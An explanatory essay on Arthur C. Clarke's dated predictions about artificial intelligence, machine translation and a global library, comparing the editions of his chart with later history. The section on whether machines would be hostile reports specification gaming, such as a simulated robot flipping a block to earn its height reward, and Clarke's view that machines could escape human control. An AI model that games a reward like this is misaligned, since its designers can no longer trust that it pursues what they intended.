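# Arthur C. Clarke's Chart of the Future and Its Dates for Artificial Intelligence

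## What is the chart, and what dates did each edition give?

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was a British science fiction writer who developed the story of *2001: A Space Odyssey* with the film director Stanley Kubrick. He also had some standing as an engineer. According to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*, he explained in the magazine *Wireless World* in 1945 how satellites in geostationary orbit could carry communications around the globe.

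*Profiles of the Future* (1962) collects essays Clarke wrote for *Playboy* and other magazines about where technology might lead. Its subtitle is *An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible*, and Clarke used "possible" strictly, separating it from the probable and the desirable in a foreword to the 1999 edition. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces that foreword along with long extracts from the text. The book's first two chapters discuss experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as electric lighting, aeroplanes and space rockets. Clarke then takes up transport, communication, energy, the human body and the thinking machine, and pushes each as far as he can imagine it going. He did not try to make the results consistent. For example, perfect communication and effortless travel would each reduce the need for the other, but he described each as if the other did not exist.

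At the end of the book, though, he put his possibilities in a single dated table, the "Chart of the Future". Dates run down the side, at ten-year intervals for the future, as far as 2100. The columns list the inventions and discoveries Clarke expected in transportation, communication and information, materials and manufacturing, biology and chemistry, and physics. Most entries are two or three words long and are not defined.

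Four of them concern thinking machines and the information such machines handle. tinerj, a member of an online forum for pilots, copied out fifteen entries with their years, and gives these four as follows:

- translating machines (1970)
- artificial intelligence (2000)
- global library (2010)
- machine intelligence exceeds ours (2080)

Clarke also expected planetary landings by 1980, fusion power and a "personal radio" by 1990, robots by 2020, control of heredity by 2030 and climate control by 2070. His list ends with a "world brain" in 2100. Time's *Science Fiction*, a magazine profile of Clarke, adds contact with intelligent extraterrestrials by 2030, artificial life by 2060 and immortality by 2090. Clarke placed robots about twenty years after artificial intelligence, and machine intelligence greater than that of humans about eighty years after it, later than artificial life and only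 ten years before immortality.

### Why the sources give different years

Other accounts of the chart differ from tinerj on two of the four entries. Some give 1990 for artificial intelligence. The dates given for the global library include 2000, 2005 and 2010.

Every year that tinerj and Time report is a multiple of ten, so the chart should have no row for 2005. A reader who reported that date probably found the words "global library" between the 2000 and 2010 rows and took the midpoint. Readers who assigned the words to the row above or below would instead report 2000 or 2010. The same explanation fits artificial intelligence, with 1990 above it and 2000 below.

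This is an inference from the pattern of disagreement, and a clear scan of the page would settle it. But it explains all the conflicting figures together, which separate copying mistakes would not. It also helps separate the reliable dates from the uncertain ones. For the global library, tinerj seems to have used the row below the entry, while the reader who reports 2000 used the row above. When two readers with opposite habits give the same year, the entry is probably on that year's row. These two agree on translating machines (1970) and fusion power (1990), so those dates look reliable.

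The date for machines surpassing people is uncertain because tinerj is the only source for it. If tinerj took the date from the row below for this entry too, the entry could fall anywhere from just after 2070 to 2080. Publicity for the book described a world of 2100 in which machines would be more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings, which fits either reading. Tinerj's years for robots and the world brain are uncertain for the same reason.

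Some conflicts between sources have nothing to do with rows. The Harvard Crimson's *The Shape of the Future*, a review from the book's first months in America, says Clarke looks "a mere fifty years ahead" to immortality and artificial life. That would be about 2013, but Time gives 2090 for immortality and 2060 for artificial life, so the reviewer was either careless or had not looked closely at the chart. Sources also disagree about the year of the book, which tinerj dates to 1960 and Time to 1963. That disagreement matters less for the chart dates than for judging how far ahead Clarke was looking when he chose them.

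### Did the dates move between editions?

Clarke slightly misremembers when the book began. In the 1999 foreword, he says it started in 1961 as a series for *Playboy*, but Worlds Without End, a website that catalogues science fiction, dates one chapter to 1960. A NASA tribute to Clarke traces his prediction of a pocket-sized personal transceiver, which is also in the book, to a 1959 essay, and other accounts say he started the series in 1958. The thinking behind the first chart therefore dates from around 1960, a few years before the book's readers saw it.

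He then revised the book three times. Harper & Row published the first revision in New York in 1973, according to the Texas A&M University Libraries catalogue entry for *Profiles of the future*. The next revision goes under several names and years. Gollancz published it in London in 1982, Pan published a paperback in 1983, and Holt, Rinehart and Winston published it in New York in 1984. Open Library lists the Gollancz volume as the "2nd rev. ed." and the Holt volume as the "1st American ed.", although the book had been available to Americans for two decades. The edition list that Arsov copies from a later paperback calls the same revision the third. Citations of "the 1982 edition" and "the 1984 edition" almost certainly refer to the same text.

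The last revision is the Millennium Edition, which Gollancz published in 1999 and Indigo reissued in paperback in 2000. According to Author Wars' online bibliography entry for *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke revised the essays further, added commentary and the new foreword, and left out the chapter "Cosmic Engineering", which had appeared in 1982.

The same bibliography does not reliably show whether Clarke revised the chart for each edition. It lists four separate texts: *Chart of the Future* for 1962, *Chart of the Future (Second Edition)* for 1973, *Chart of the Future (Third Edition)* for 1982 and *Chart of the Future (Millennium Edition)* for 1999. This suggests that he redrew the chart every time, but some printings seem to be filed under the wrong text. The Holt volume of 1984 is under the original chart, the Gollancz volume with the book number that Open Library dates to 1982 is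 under the second, and only the Pan paperback of 1983 is under the third. All three run to 255 pages and look like one revision, so they should contain the same chart, and at least two of the three filings must be wrong. The bibliographers may simply have given each revised edition its own heading without comparing the charts line by line. The list cannot support the opposite theory either, that Clarke left the chart unchanged until 1999, because that theory depends on the Holt volume's place under the 1962 heading, which is one of the doubtful filings.

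Clarke's revisions to the chapters give some indirect evidence about whether he changed the chart's dates, but it is mixed. *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C. Clarke* (2010), a review of the 1984 printing, says that much of the original speculation had given way to established fact, with new speculation to take account of advances in computing. Arsov compared many passages in the 1962 and 1999 texts and found that Clarke had changed expectations about time, such as replacing "within another generation" with "soon". He could well have moved an entry on the chart too. Yet the 1999 edition keeps a scenario in which the Soviet Union has a powerful television satellite above Asia by 1970. Clarke only added a postscript to that chapter, saying that nearly everything in it had come about sooner than he imagined. He may have left expired dates on the chart as well.

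That last habit matters here because tinerj's post does not name the edition. Clarke would hardly have forecast anything for 1970 in a chart he drew afresh in 1973 or later. So tinerj had either the first edition or a later one that kept the old dates, and in both cases the date for translating machines goes back to 1962. The other three dates probably do too, though a partly revised chart could have mixed old dates with new ones. Time's three dates can be traced to 1962 with more confidence, because the magazine was writing when *The Promise of Space* (1968) was Clarke's latest non-fiction book, five years before any revision existed.

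| Entry | 1962 | 1973 | 1982 (United States: 1984) | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| translating machines | 1970 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| artificial intelligence | between 1990 and 2000 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| global library | between 2000 and 2010 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080, or up to ten years earlier | unknown | unknown | unknown |

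The 1962 column is reconstructed from secondary sources. "Unknown" means that no evidence ties a date to that edition, so the date may have changed or stayed the same.

### "With what, not with when"

In the book's introduction, Clarke writes that it is impossible to predict the future and that detailed attempts look ludicrous within a few years. He says the book has nothing to do with time scales, and that it makes no difference to him whether people can do a thing in ten years or in ten thousand, because his only concern is "with what, not with when". This wording comes from the 1999 edition, but Arsov, who flags many departures from the 1962 text, flags none here.

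Clarke nevertheless printed a chart with years on it, and the introduction shows that he enjoyed being right about dates. Just before the disclaimer, he checks the dates in his first novel, *Prelude to Space*, which he wrote in 1947. He had put the first impact on the Moon in 1959, which he counts as exactly right. He had put manned satellites in 1970 and a Moon landing in 1978, both too late, and he offers this as proof of his "innate conservatism". He also admits that he, like other enthusiasts for space flight, overestimated how long it would take.

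The chart can be read as a bit of fun. The Harvard Crimson's reviewer thought Clarke was "not always serious about his predictions", and some of the later rows are hard to take any other way. A more generous reading treats the dates as a rough guide to order and spacing, with translation early, artificial intelligence around the end of the century, and superior machines much later. The introduction gives this reading some support, because Clarke says there that he cannot imagine any achievable feat taking more than the next hundred years, which from 1962 means until 2062. The chart puts machines that exceed human intelligence a decade or two after that, among the things he thought hardest or most remote.

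The dates can be checked under either reading, because Clarke chose particular years and people have quoted them as predictions ever since. The disclaimer and the spacing of the rows are both reasons to excuse an error of a few years, but the disclaimer is a much weaker excuse for an error of thirty years.

### How to score an entry

Checking a chart date requires deciding when the thing arrived, and the labels are so short that the answer depends heavily on what counts as arrival. On the most lenient reading, an entry comes true when a working example first exists, however crude or rare. On the most demanding reading, it comes true when something that does what Clarke's text describes is in general use. The date error is the year of arrival minus the chart date, so it is positive when the thing came later than Clarke said.

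As an invented example, suppose the 1962 chart listed "automatic barbers" for 1980. An engineer demonstrates a machine in 1975 that can give a volunteer one style of haircut. By 2005, most towns have a machine that cuts anyone's hair the way they ask. The date error is −5 years on the lenient reading and +25 on the demanding one. Someone who quoted only one figure could call Clarke slightly too cautious or wildly optimistic, depending on which they chose.

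When an entry falls between two rows, its error is also a range. If the barbers had been placed between 1980 and 1990, the demanding error would range from +15 to +25.

It is also not entirely clear what a date on the chart means. Time wrote that things would happen "by" the years it quoted, which would make an early arrival a success. If Clarke meant "around" those years, an arrival twenty years early is as much a miss as one twenty years late. The sign of the date error distinguishes early arrivals from late ones.

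Each edition should be judged separately, because a forecast counts from the year of the edition that makes it. If Clarke had moved the barbers from 1980 to 2000 in the 1982 edition, the demanding error would shrink from +25 to +5. But that would be a new forecast, made with twenty more years of evidence and again looking eighteen years ahead, and the error of the 1962 forecast would still be +25. A date that had already passed when an edition came out is not a forecast in that edition, so the 1970 date for translating machines counts only when judging Clarke's 1962 forecasts.

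## What did Clarke mean by the AI entries, and did he give the same dates elsewhere?

For the two entries about machine intelligence, the demanding reading depends on what Clarke describes in the chapter "The Obsolescence of Man". A set of reader's notes on the book, *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke*, traces the chapter to the July 1961 issue of *Playboy*, which printed it as "Machina ex Deux".

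Clarke begins with the ape-men who first picked up sticks and stones. Using tools favoured an upright posture and skilful hands, so the ape-men evolved into humans and their own kind died out. He expected humans to be succeeded in turn, this time by one of their own tools, the computer.

### Why Clarke expected machines to surpass people

Clarke rejected the argument that a computer could never be more intelligent than its programmer because it only follows the programmer's instructions. Many people at the time found this argument comforting, but he called it "wholly fallacious". He also thought it would be no comfort even if it were true, and quoted Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, to explain why. People might be able to understand everything a machine does but need years to work out what it did in a moment, by which time their criticism would be too late. So even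 a machine less intelligent than people could escape their control by being faster.

Clarke then argued that nothing physical rules out a machine as capable as a brain. He estimated that a human brain has ten billion neurons and treated each one as a switch. In the 1950s a neurophysiologist had said that an electronic copy would be as large as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it, but that calculation was based on vacuum tubes. According to the 1962 text as Arsov describes it, a copy built with transistors would fit on a single floor of the building.

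Clarke thought a computer as powerful as a brain need be no bigger than a matchbox. Engineers in the 1950s could pack up to 100,000 electronic components into a cubic foot. The brain packs its ten billion neurons into a tenth of a cubic foot, which makes it about a million times denser. But electronic components were already a million times faster than neurons, and one fast component can do the work of many slow ones.

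These numbers are rough. Modern counts give about 86 billion neurons, and a neuron does more than a switch. But components have improved so much since 1961 that an error by a factor of ten or even a thousand would only have delayed the result. The more serious problem is that a matchbox full of components does nothing intelligent unless someone knows how to connect them, and Clarke admitted that nobody fully understood how the brain works.

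He suggested two ways round this, in passages quoted in the research consultancy Arb's 2022 scoring of his predictions. The first was to have computers do the designing. Machine intelligence would start to go beyond human thought "as soon as the second generation of computers appears", meaning computers designed and built by other, "almost intelligent" computers. The second was to grow the first real thinking machines instead of constructing them. A computer would start out simple, with a goal, and look for ways to reach it by making its own circuits, perhaps by growing networks. Experimenters had already built a few crude devices that rewired themselves when their circumstances changed.

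The idea of growing a machine is probably the best guess in the chapter. Engineers today give a neural network a goal and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of connections without anyone designing the result in detail. The idea also answers the argument about programmers better than Wiener does, because if nobody designed the circuits, the designer's intelligence doesn't obviously limit what they can do.

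Clarke therefore expected machines to become "much more intelligent than their builders". He added that bodies made of flesh spend most of their energy rebuilding themselves and can survive in only a tiny part of the universe. Machines can tolerate extreme heat, cold and pressure, and can wait for centuries on a long journey. Clarke also believed that intelligence develops through struggle, so he thought it might develop fully only in space, where conditions are fiercer and more complex than on Earth.

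### The companion and Turing's game

Clarke expected a period of partnership before the machines took over. For "a few generations, perhaps", everyone would go through life with an electronic companion that might be no bigger than a transistor radio. It would handle the humbler tasks, and he compared its abilities to those of Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories.

It would also be able to stand in for its owner on the telephone so well that callers could not tell the difference. This is a version of a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed as a test of whether machines think. Someone converses with an unseen partner by teleprinter and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. Clarke wrote that Turing's game might be an integral part of social life "a century from now", or around 2060.

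People might also merge with machines for a time, so that a person could become a spaceship or a television network. But Clarke thought the living part would eventually become a hindrance. He did not regret this, because no individual lives forever and he saw no reason for a species to expect to.

Judging by the chapter, "Artificial intelligence" means a machine that really thinks, unlike the "high-speed morons" of the day. Turing's game is the only test of this that Clarke mentions. "Machine intelligence exceeds ours" seems to require more. Clarke wrote of machines "both more intelligent and more versatile than men", so a machine that beats people at one task, such as chess, would not be enough.

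### Would the machines be hostile?

Clarke thought the idea of malevolent machines so absurd that it was hardly worth refuting. He wrote that people who imagine machines as enemies are projecting aggressive instincts that humans inherited from the jungle and machines do not have. He also claimed that more intelligent beings are more cooperative.

The point about instincts is a good reply to stories in which robots hate people, but a machine can do harm without hating anyone. Arb marks the claim wrong and labels it "Anti orthogonality thesis". The orthogonality thesis is the view that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If this is right, greater intelligence makes a machine better at achieving its goals, and it will cooperate only where that helps.

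As evidence, Arb cites AI systems that achieved a goal as written but not as intended, from examples collected by Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and her colleagues. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. Such examples show that a machine can act against its designers' intentions without malice. They are weaker evidence about whether cooperation grows with intelligence, because these systems were too simple to understand what their designers wanted.

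Clarke's own writing gives a better reason to doubt him. In the same chapter, he writes that machines may one day think humanity "off the face of the Earth". He seems to have believed that this could happen without hostility and would be no great loss. That is mostly a view about what matters, and later events cannot prove it right or wrong.

### Clarke's other dates

Clarke often spoke about thinking machines in the years after the book, and his dates soon moved away from the chart. In 1964 he told viewers of the BBC series *Horizon* that computers were still complete morons, but would start to think in another generation and eventually out-think their makers. A generation from 1964 is roughly the 1990s, which still fits the chart's date for artificial intelligence. He didn't say when machines would out-think their makers.

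He was also working on *2001: A Space Odyssey* at this time. In a 1999 postscript to the chapter, which Arsov reproduces, he recalled that 1992 had seemed a reasonable date for a computer like HAL, which runs the spaceship in the film. HAL holds conversations, reads lips and outwits most of the crew, so 1992 was a date for artificial intelligence in a fairly demanding sense.

In his essay *The Mind of the Machine*, which *Playboy* published in December 1968, Clarke gives no year for thinking machines but expects the later steps to follow quickly. Once machines reach the borders of intelligence, he wrote, they will improve themselves in a kind of chain reaction. After a few generations of computers, each perhaps lasting only months, the intelligent machine will give way to the "ultraintelligent" one. He took this idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom he quotes as saying that the first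 ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make.

The essay also gives clues about timing. Clarke described ultraintelligent machines as "just below our horizon" and expected even superior people's abilities to be unsaleable long before the late 21st century. He thought that many people alive when he wrote might see a society of "full unemployment". Someone born in 1968 would be 112 in 2080, so Clarke must have had an earlier date in mind for that society.

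He was more careful about what machines could do at the time. A program called Doctor had recently imitated a psychiatrist so well that 60 per cent of its patients refused to believe they had been talking to a computer. Clarke was unimpressed, because people need very little encouragement to talk about themselves. The clearest standard he gave for artificial intelligence was a Turing test covering the whole range of human affairs, and he said that nobody was close to building a machine that could pass it.

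In a talk at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Clarke said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive "by the year 2001". He named their arrival and contact with extraterrestrials as the two developments that would make all other forecasts worthless. The printed talk has no date, but he must have given it in 1970, because he says that the satellite Early Bird, launched in April 1965, is five years old and that the first Intelsat IV, launched in January 1971, is due to go up the following year.

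Around the turn of the millennium, Clarke wrote a mock history of the coming century in which artificial intelligence reaches human level in 2020. The 1999 postscript admits that a computer like HAL had proved far harder to build than enthusiasts imagined, and that some of their predictions were now embarrassing to read. These included Clarke's own Caltech forecast, whose date was still two years away.

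### Was 2080 ever his considered view?

The chapter offers some support for 2080. If artificial intelligence arrived around 2000 and people then lived with electronic companions for "a few generations", machines would take over in the second half of the 21st century. Turing's game becoming a normal part of social life around 2060 fits the same timetable. Clarke could have reached a date near 2080 by counting forward from his own chapter.

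But another part of the chapter points to a much earlier date. If machines pass human thought as soon as computers design computers, the two entries should be close together, but the chart places them about eighty years apart. Clarke also wrote that machines might be more intelligent than people "in the very near future". That wording comes from the 1999 text, though Arsov does not mark it as a change.

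By 1968 Clarke had settled on the faster version, and in 1970 he expected the machines about eighty years earlier than the chart's date. Good's argument, published in 1965, may well have changed his mind, since Clarke was using Good's word "ultraintelligent" by 1968. The Caltech date was not a careful estimate either. Clarke had just said that nobody knew when such machines would come, and the talk was about life in 2001, the year in the title of his film. The timeline that included 2020 was partly a joke.

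The 2080 date was probably a loose guess that Clarke made in 1962, perhaps without much thought, and had dropped within eight years. People who quote it as Clarke's belief leave out most of what he said on the subject. His other dates for machines at or above human level range from 1992 to 2020.

### How Arb scored Clarke

Arb's scoring is the most systematic attempt to measure Clarke's record. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked for it to find out whether past futurists had been any good at predicting. He chose Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein because they were the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, not because they were remembered for accurate forecasts.

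In about eight weeks, Arb gathered roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction and searched it for predictions. It scored each prediction 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right), and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient and not based on any trend).

Clarke's strict accuracy on technology, which counts only the claims with full marks, was 48%, but his average score was 14%. The figures differ so much because the score also depends on how difficult the prediction was and how far ahead it looked. In Arb's spreadsheet, a correct claim about technology 37 years ahead gets 0.63 points at difficulty 2 and 1.26 at difficulty 4. The average is therefore low partly because Arb thought many of Clarke's predictions were easy.

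Arb took at least nine claims from "The Obsolescence of Man":

| Claim | Deadline Arb used | Mark out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first thinking machines may be grown | 1997 | 2 |
| Computers will pursue goals by building their own circuits | 1997 | 2 |
| Electronic cells could be far more efficient than brain cells | 1997 | 1 |
| People will have a pocket-sized electronic companion | 1997 | 1 |
| The companion will do the work of a secretary and valet | 1997 | 0 |
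| A machine will pass for its owner on the telephone | 1997 | 0 |
| Intelligent machines will not be malevolent | 1997 | 0 |
| Machines will surpass people once computers design computers | 2010 | 0 |
| People will move their consciousness between machines | 2010 | 0 |

Arb's deadlines are a serious problem. Clarke gave no dates for most of these claims, so Arb supplied them, usually by allowing 37 years. It dates the book to 1960, which makes the deadline 1997. But the telephone claim comes from the passage about "a century from now", so it is not due until about 2060. Arb's note beside the 0 even links to a news story about a bank theft that used a cloned voice.

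Both 2010 deadlines are doubtful too. Clarke thought "our great-grandchildren" might move between machines, and fifty years is too short for that. The chapter gives no date for the claim about computers designing computers, and the chart puts machines that exceed human intelligence sixty or seventy years after Arb's deadline.

The choice of deadline can change whether a prediction is marked right. In the 1964 BBC broadcast, Clarke said that people would be able to contact each other anywhere, and do business from Tahiti or Bali, "perhaps only fifty years from now". Arb gave him until 2014 for mobile phone calls and marked him right. For remote work, it quoted the same words but used the year 2000, and marked him wrong.

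The nine claims score 6 marks out of 18, or 6 out of 12 without the three that were not yet due. The companion would probably also score higher with a later deadline, since smartphones became common about ten years after 1997.

Clarke may also not have written everything that Arb scored. A large share of the claims come from *July 20, 2019: Life in the 21st Century* (1986), which was published under his name, but one reviewer says he wrote only its introduction and epilogue. Eight of the first fourteen claims that Arb files under AI are from this book, including one that AI would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" in 2019. If the reviewer is right, the 48% largely measures other people's predictions.

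Arb also treats some jokes as forecasts. In one passage of the 1986 book, the author refers to "the modest cough of the minor prophet", and his dictating machine interrupts to complain that he has already used the phrase in three other documents. Arb counts this as two predictions, one about speech recognition and one about AI that can criticise writing. Clarke had made nearly the same joke in *Profiles of the Future*, so he probably did write this passage.

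Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record looked "fine". He thought Clarke had been right about as often as Asimov, but on less impressive predictions, many about technical details of rockets. He used the result to defend present-day forecasts about advanced AI, arguing that if novelists guessing casually could be right nearly half the time, the failures of past futurists are a poor reason to ignore forecasts made with much more care.

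Dan Luu, a software engineer who in 2022 reviewed the records of well-known futurists, disagreed. He thought that people who grade futurists tend to give too much credit for vague or obvious claims. When he applied a stricter standard, most of the futurists he reviewed were wrong far more often than right.

Arb's spreadsheet gives Luu some support. Arb gives Clarke full marks for the claim about computers building their own circuits, with the note "vague, trivial", and for doubting that people would travel at the speed of light by 2010. Generous marks like these raise his score, but the early deadlines lower it, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. The 48% is therefore weak evidence for either side.

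It is even weaker evidence about the chart. Arb's list is alphabetical, and from A to S it contains none of the chart's entries, although artificial intelligence, the global library and machine intelligence would all fall in that range. Arb scored what Clarke wrote in his chapters and usually had to guess the dates, even though Clarke had printed dates at the back of the book.

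## Did translating machines and the global library arrive on time?

The earliest of Clarke's four dates is 1970, for translating machines, which he hardly describes. "The Obsolescence of Man" includes translation in a list of things that computers had already done and almost everyone had recently thought impossible. That wording comes from the 1999 text and may not date from 1962. Arsov marks no change in the passage, but he also leaves unmarked a remark beside it about the chess computer Deep Blue, which Clarke must have added in the late 1990s. If the list does go back to 1962, Clarke believed that computers could already translate when he drew the chart, so the entry must mean a better machine than the ones he had read about.

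### What machines could translate by 1962

The most famous of those machines was an IBM 701 computer that translated Russian into English in front of journalists in New York on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and English versions came out almost at once. The New York Times put the story on its front page. IBM had developed the program with Georgetown University. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reports that it had only six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. It translated a little over 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry.

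Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and a set of code numbers. The codes determined which rule the program applied and what it looked for in the neighbouring entries. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program chose "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". Another rule reversed the order of two words, so the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general".

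The program did not analyse sentences into nouns, verbs and phrases, and it could look only at the items next to the one it was translating. The Russian sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. The twenty or so sentences on subjects other than chemistry impressed the journalists most, but the linguists had written dictionary entries specifically to make those sentences work.

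Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating several languages in important fields. That meant 1959 at the latest. Clarke's date of 1970 was eleven years later and looks cautious by comparison.

Machine translation research was already in trouble when Clarke's book came out. The Georgetown group had dropped the 1954 method within months of getting its first large grant in 1956. In 1962, after eight years of work, the group tried to produce usable translations, but editors had to correct them. The corrected versions took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

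### The verdict of 1966

In 1964, the American government agencies paying for machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. The committee defined machine translation as a computer turning a text into a useful translation without any human editing. It found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine in this sense (ALPAC, 1966).

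It printed four programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One program translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another gave several alternatives for many words and left readers to choose, as in "countries of the world/peace" (the Russian word *mir* means both).

The committee also reported an experiment that tested how well people could use machine translations, compared with people who read human translations of the same documents.

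| Subject | Machine output | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics | corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences | uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences | corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are smaller than they might seem from the samples, because a scientist could probably still learn roughly what a Russian paper contained. But the machines weren't saving much money. The US Air Force spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on machine translation with human correction, against $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government translation service charged only $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts thought its text was better than the Air Force's.

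ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee quoted Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that nobody could say when. He thought that a machine would have to "understand" what it was translating, and that nobody knew how to make one do that.

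Many people condemned the report as biased. Hutchins (1996) points out that the committee considered only the US government's need to read Russian. But Hutchins (1981) finds the report's pessimism unsurprising, because the system the Air Force installed in 1964 was only slightly better than translating word by word. The report nearly ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade.

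### From Systran to live speech

Clarke's date fell in the middle of this slump, and a working system arrived almost exactly on time. Toma (1976), a paper by the developer of the Systran program, says the Air Force began using it for Russian scientific texts in 1969. Hutchins (2014), in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, gives 1970. The translations were read by a small group of specialists who put up with crude English because they wanted the information quickly. The European Commission adopted Systran in 1976. That year the Canadian system Meteo began translating weather reports, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases.

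These programs still relied on rules that linguists had written. Around 1990, IBM researchers published experiments with a system that had no grammatical rules. It worked out likely translations statistically from a large collection of texts that people had translated. This approach came to dominate the field, partly because researchers no longer needed to know the languages well. Meanwhile, the public got free translation on the web, from Babelfish in the late 1990s and later from Google Translate. Hutchins dates the mass market for machine translation to this period.

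The translations were often poor because the statistical systems translated a sentence in fragments and then tried to put the fragments in order. In September 2016 Google began replacing its system with a neural network, which processes the whole sentence before it produces the first translated word. When Google asked people to compare the two systems on simple, isolated sentences, the network made about 60 per cent fewer errors on average.

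In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Samuel Läubli and two colleagues then asked professional translators to judge entire documents instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. A sentence can read well by itself and still use the wrong pronoun, or call something by a different name than the previous sentence did.

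Tests have become harder since then. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave systems whole documents of several paragraphs, chose more complex texts, and had professional annotators judge the results. *HardMTBench*, a benchmark that *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, concentrates on Chinese and English texts in specialist fields. The search for harder material suggests that the best systems no longer struggle with ordinary prose.

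Automatic scores need more caution. The Chinese company Tencent reported that its translation model came first in 30 of 31 language pairs in the same 2025 competition, but that was a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that these metrics may favour systems that generate several translations and use a similar metric to pick one. A ranking also does not show how close the winner is to a good human translator.

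Translation of live speech came later, with Microsoft previewing it in Skype in December 2014. In January 2025 researchers at Meta described in *Nature* a single model that translates speech in 101 languages into speech in 36. On a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, it scored up to 23 per cent higher than earlier systems, which chained together separate programs for recognising, translating and speaking. By the end of 2025 Apple and Google both offered translation of conversations through headphones. A short delay is hard to avoid, because the most important word may come at the end of the sentence, as verbs often do in German.

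### How far out was 1970?

The system that the Air Force installed in 1964 is a better choice for the arrival of the translating machine than the 1954 program, because people used it on documents they wanted to read. It gives a date error of −6 years. The most lenient reading would count the 1954 program, which came sixteen years before the chart date, but that program could translate little except the sentences its makers had prepared. It also came eight years before Clarke's book, so counting it would credit him with forecasting something that already existed. Using Systran instead would make the error −1 or 0.

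The demanding reading requires general use, which rules out everything before free web translation in the late 1990s and gives an error of about +27 years. It is doubtful that those early services count, because readers often had to puzzle out their output, much as ALPAC's readers had. The best date is probably 2016, when neural translation arrived, which gives an error of +46 years.

Someone who thinks a translating machine should handle conversation might prefer 2025, or +55, but Clarke doesn't seem to have expected that of it. When he discussed how people would overcome the language barrier, in *The Social Consequences of the Communications Satellites* (early 1962), he thought satellite television might give the world a common language within a lifetime, and that it would be Mandarin, English or Russian.

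The obstacle was mainly technical. Money mattered too, since ALPAC saw no pressing need for machine translation when human translators were doing the job well enough. The lost funding may have set the field back a decade, but it can't explain a delay of more than forty years. The methods that eventually worked needed enormous collections of translated text and computers powerful enough to learn from them. The specifications Hutchins gives for the IBM 701 imply that the drums holding its dictionary had room for about 41,000 characters, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

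### The library on the home screen

Clarke described the global library much more fully, and his best account of it is in the same essay on satellites, written for the magazine *Horizon*. He imagined a "Central Library, or Memory Bank" that would be a permanent part of the world's communications network. Readers could call up anything from the Declaration of Independence to the latest best seller on a screen at home. The text would reach them through the nearest satellite, and they could save a copy in their own electronic library. Anyone on Earth who knew how to dial the right numbers would have "immediate access to all printed knowledge".

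Clarke is a little more cautious in the book. In its chapter on communications, which he reprinted almost unchanged in 1999, he promises copies of any document from "central libraries and information banks", but says only that books "may one day" follow. He gives no date for the library, but he does suggest that newspapers might exist only in electronic form half a century after he wrote it, in about 2012, which fits the chart's date of 2000 to 2010 for the library.

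Clarke wasn't worried about storage. He had read about a device that could hold everything written in the past ten thousand years inside a six-foot cube. He was right about this, since at about a megabyte per book, the plain text of 40 million books now fits on a couple of large hard drives. He thought the harder problem was encoding and indexing all that literature so that people could retrieve any part of it. He called this problem "staggering", but said people would have to solve it before libraries collapsed under the weight of their books.

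Clarke remembered this differently in his April 1999 foreword. He wrote that in 1962 he would have believed that a book-sized object would one day hold a whole library, but would have protested that "no imaginable technology" could let him find any page, or even any word, in an instant.

Both statements can be true. In the essay, readers need to know the right numbers to dial, as they would for a telephone call. This describes a catalogue, in which someone has numbered each item and readers must look up the number to find the text. Clarke did not foresee search by content, in which a reader types a few words without knowing which book contains them.

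This works by listing every place where each word occurs. Scholars had made such lists, called concordances, by hand for the Bible and other important books. In 1966 ALPAC noted that a concordance, once a life's work, now took a few weeks with a computer. So the technology was imaginable in the 1960s, and Clarke would only have had to picture it becoming millions of times faster.

### The web and the scanned books

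The network came first. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 while working at the physics laboratory CERN, and opened it to people outside the laboratory in 1991. It has no central library, because anyone can publish a page from their own computer. It hardly uses satellites either, since almost all data between continents travels through undersea cables. Clarke had dismissed these cables in the essay as having little room for improvement.

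The web filled with new writing, but most older books remained on paper. Volunteers for Project Gutenberg had been copying out-of-copyright books into computers since 1971, one at a time. In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan millions of books from the New York Public Library and the university libraries of Harvard, Michigan, Stanford and Oxford. Its machines photographed the pages, and software converted the images to text so that people could search every word.

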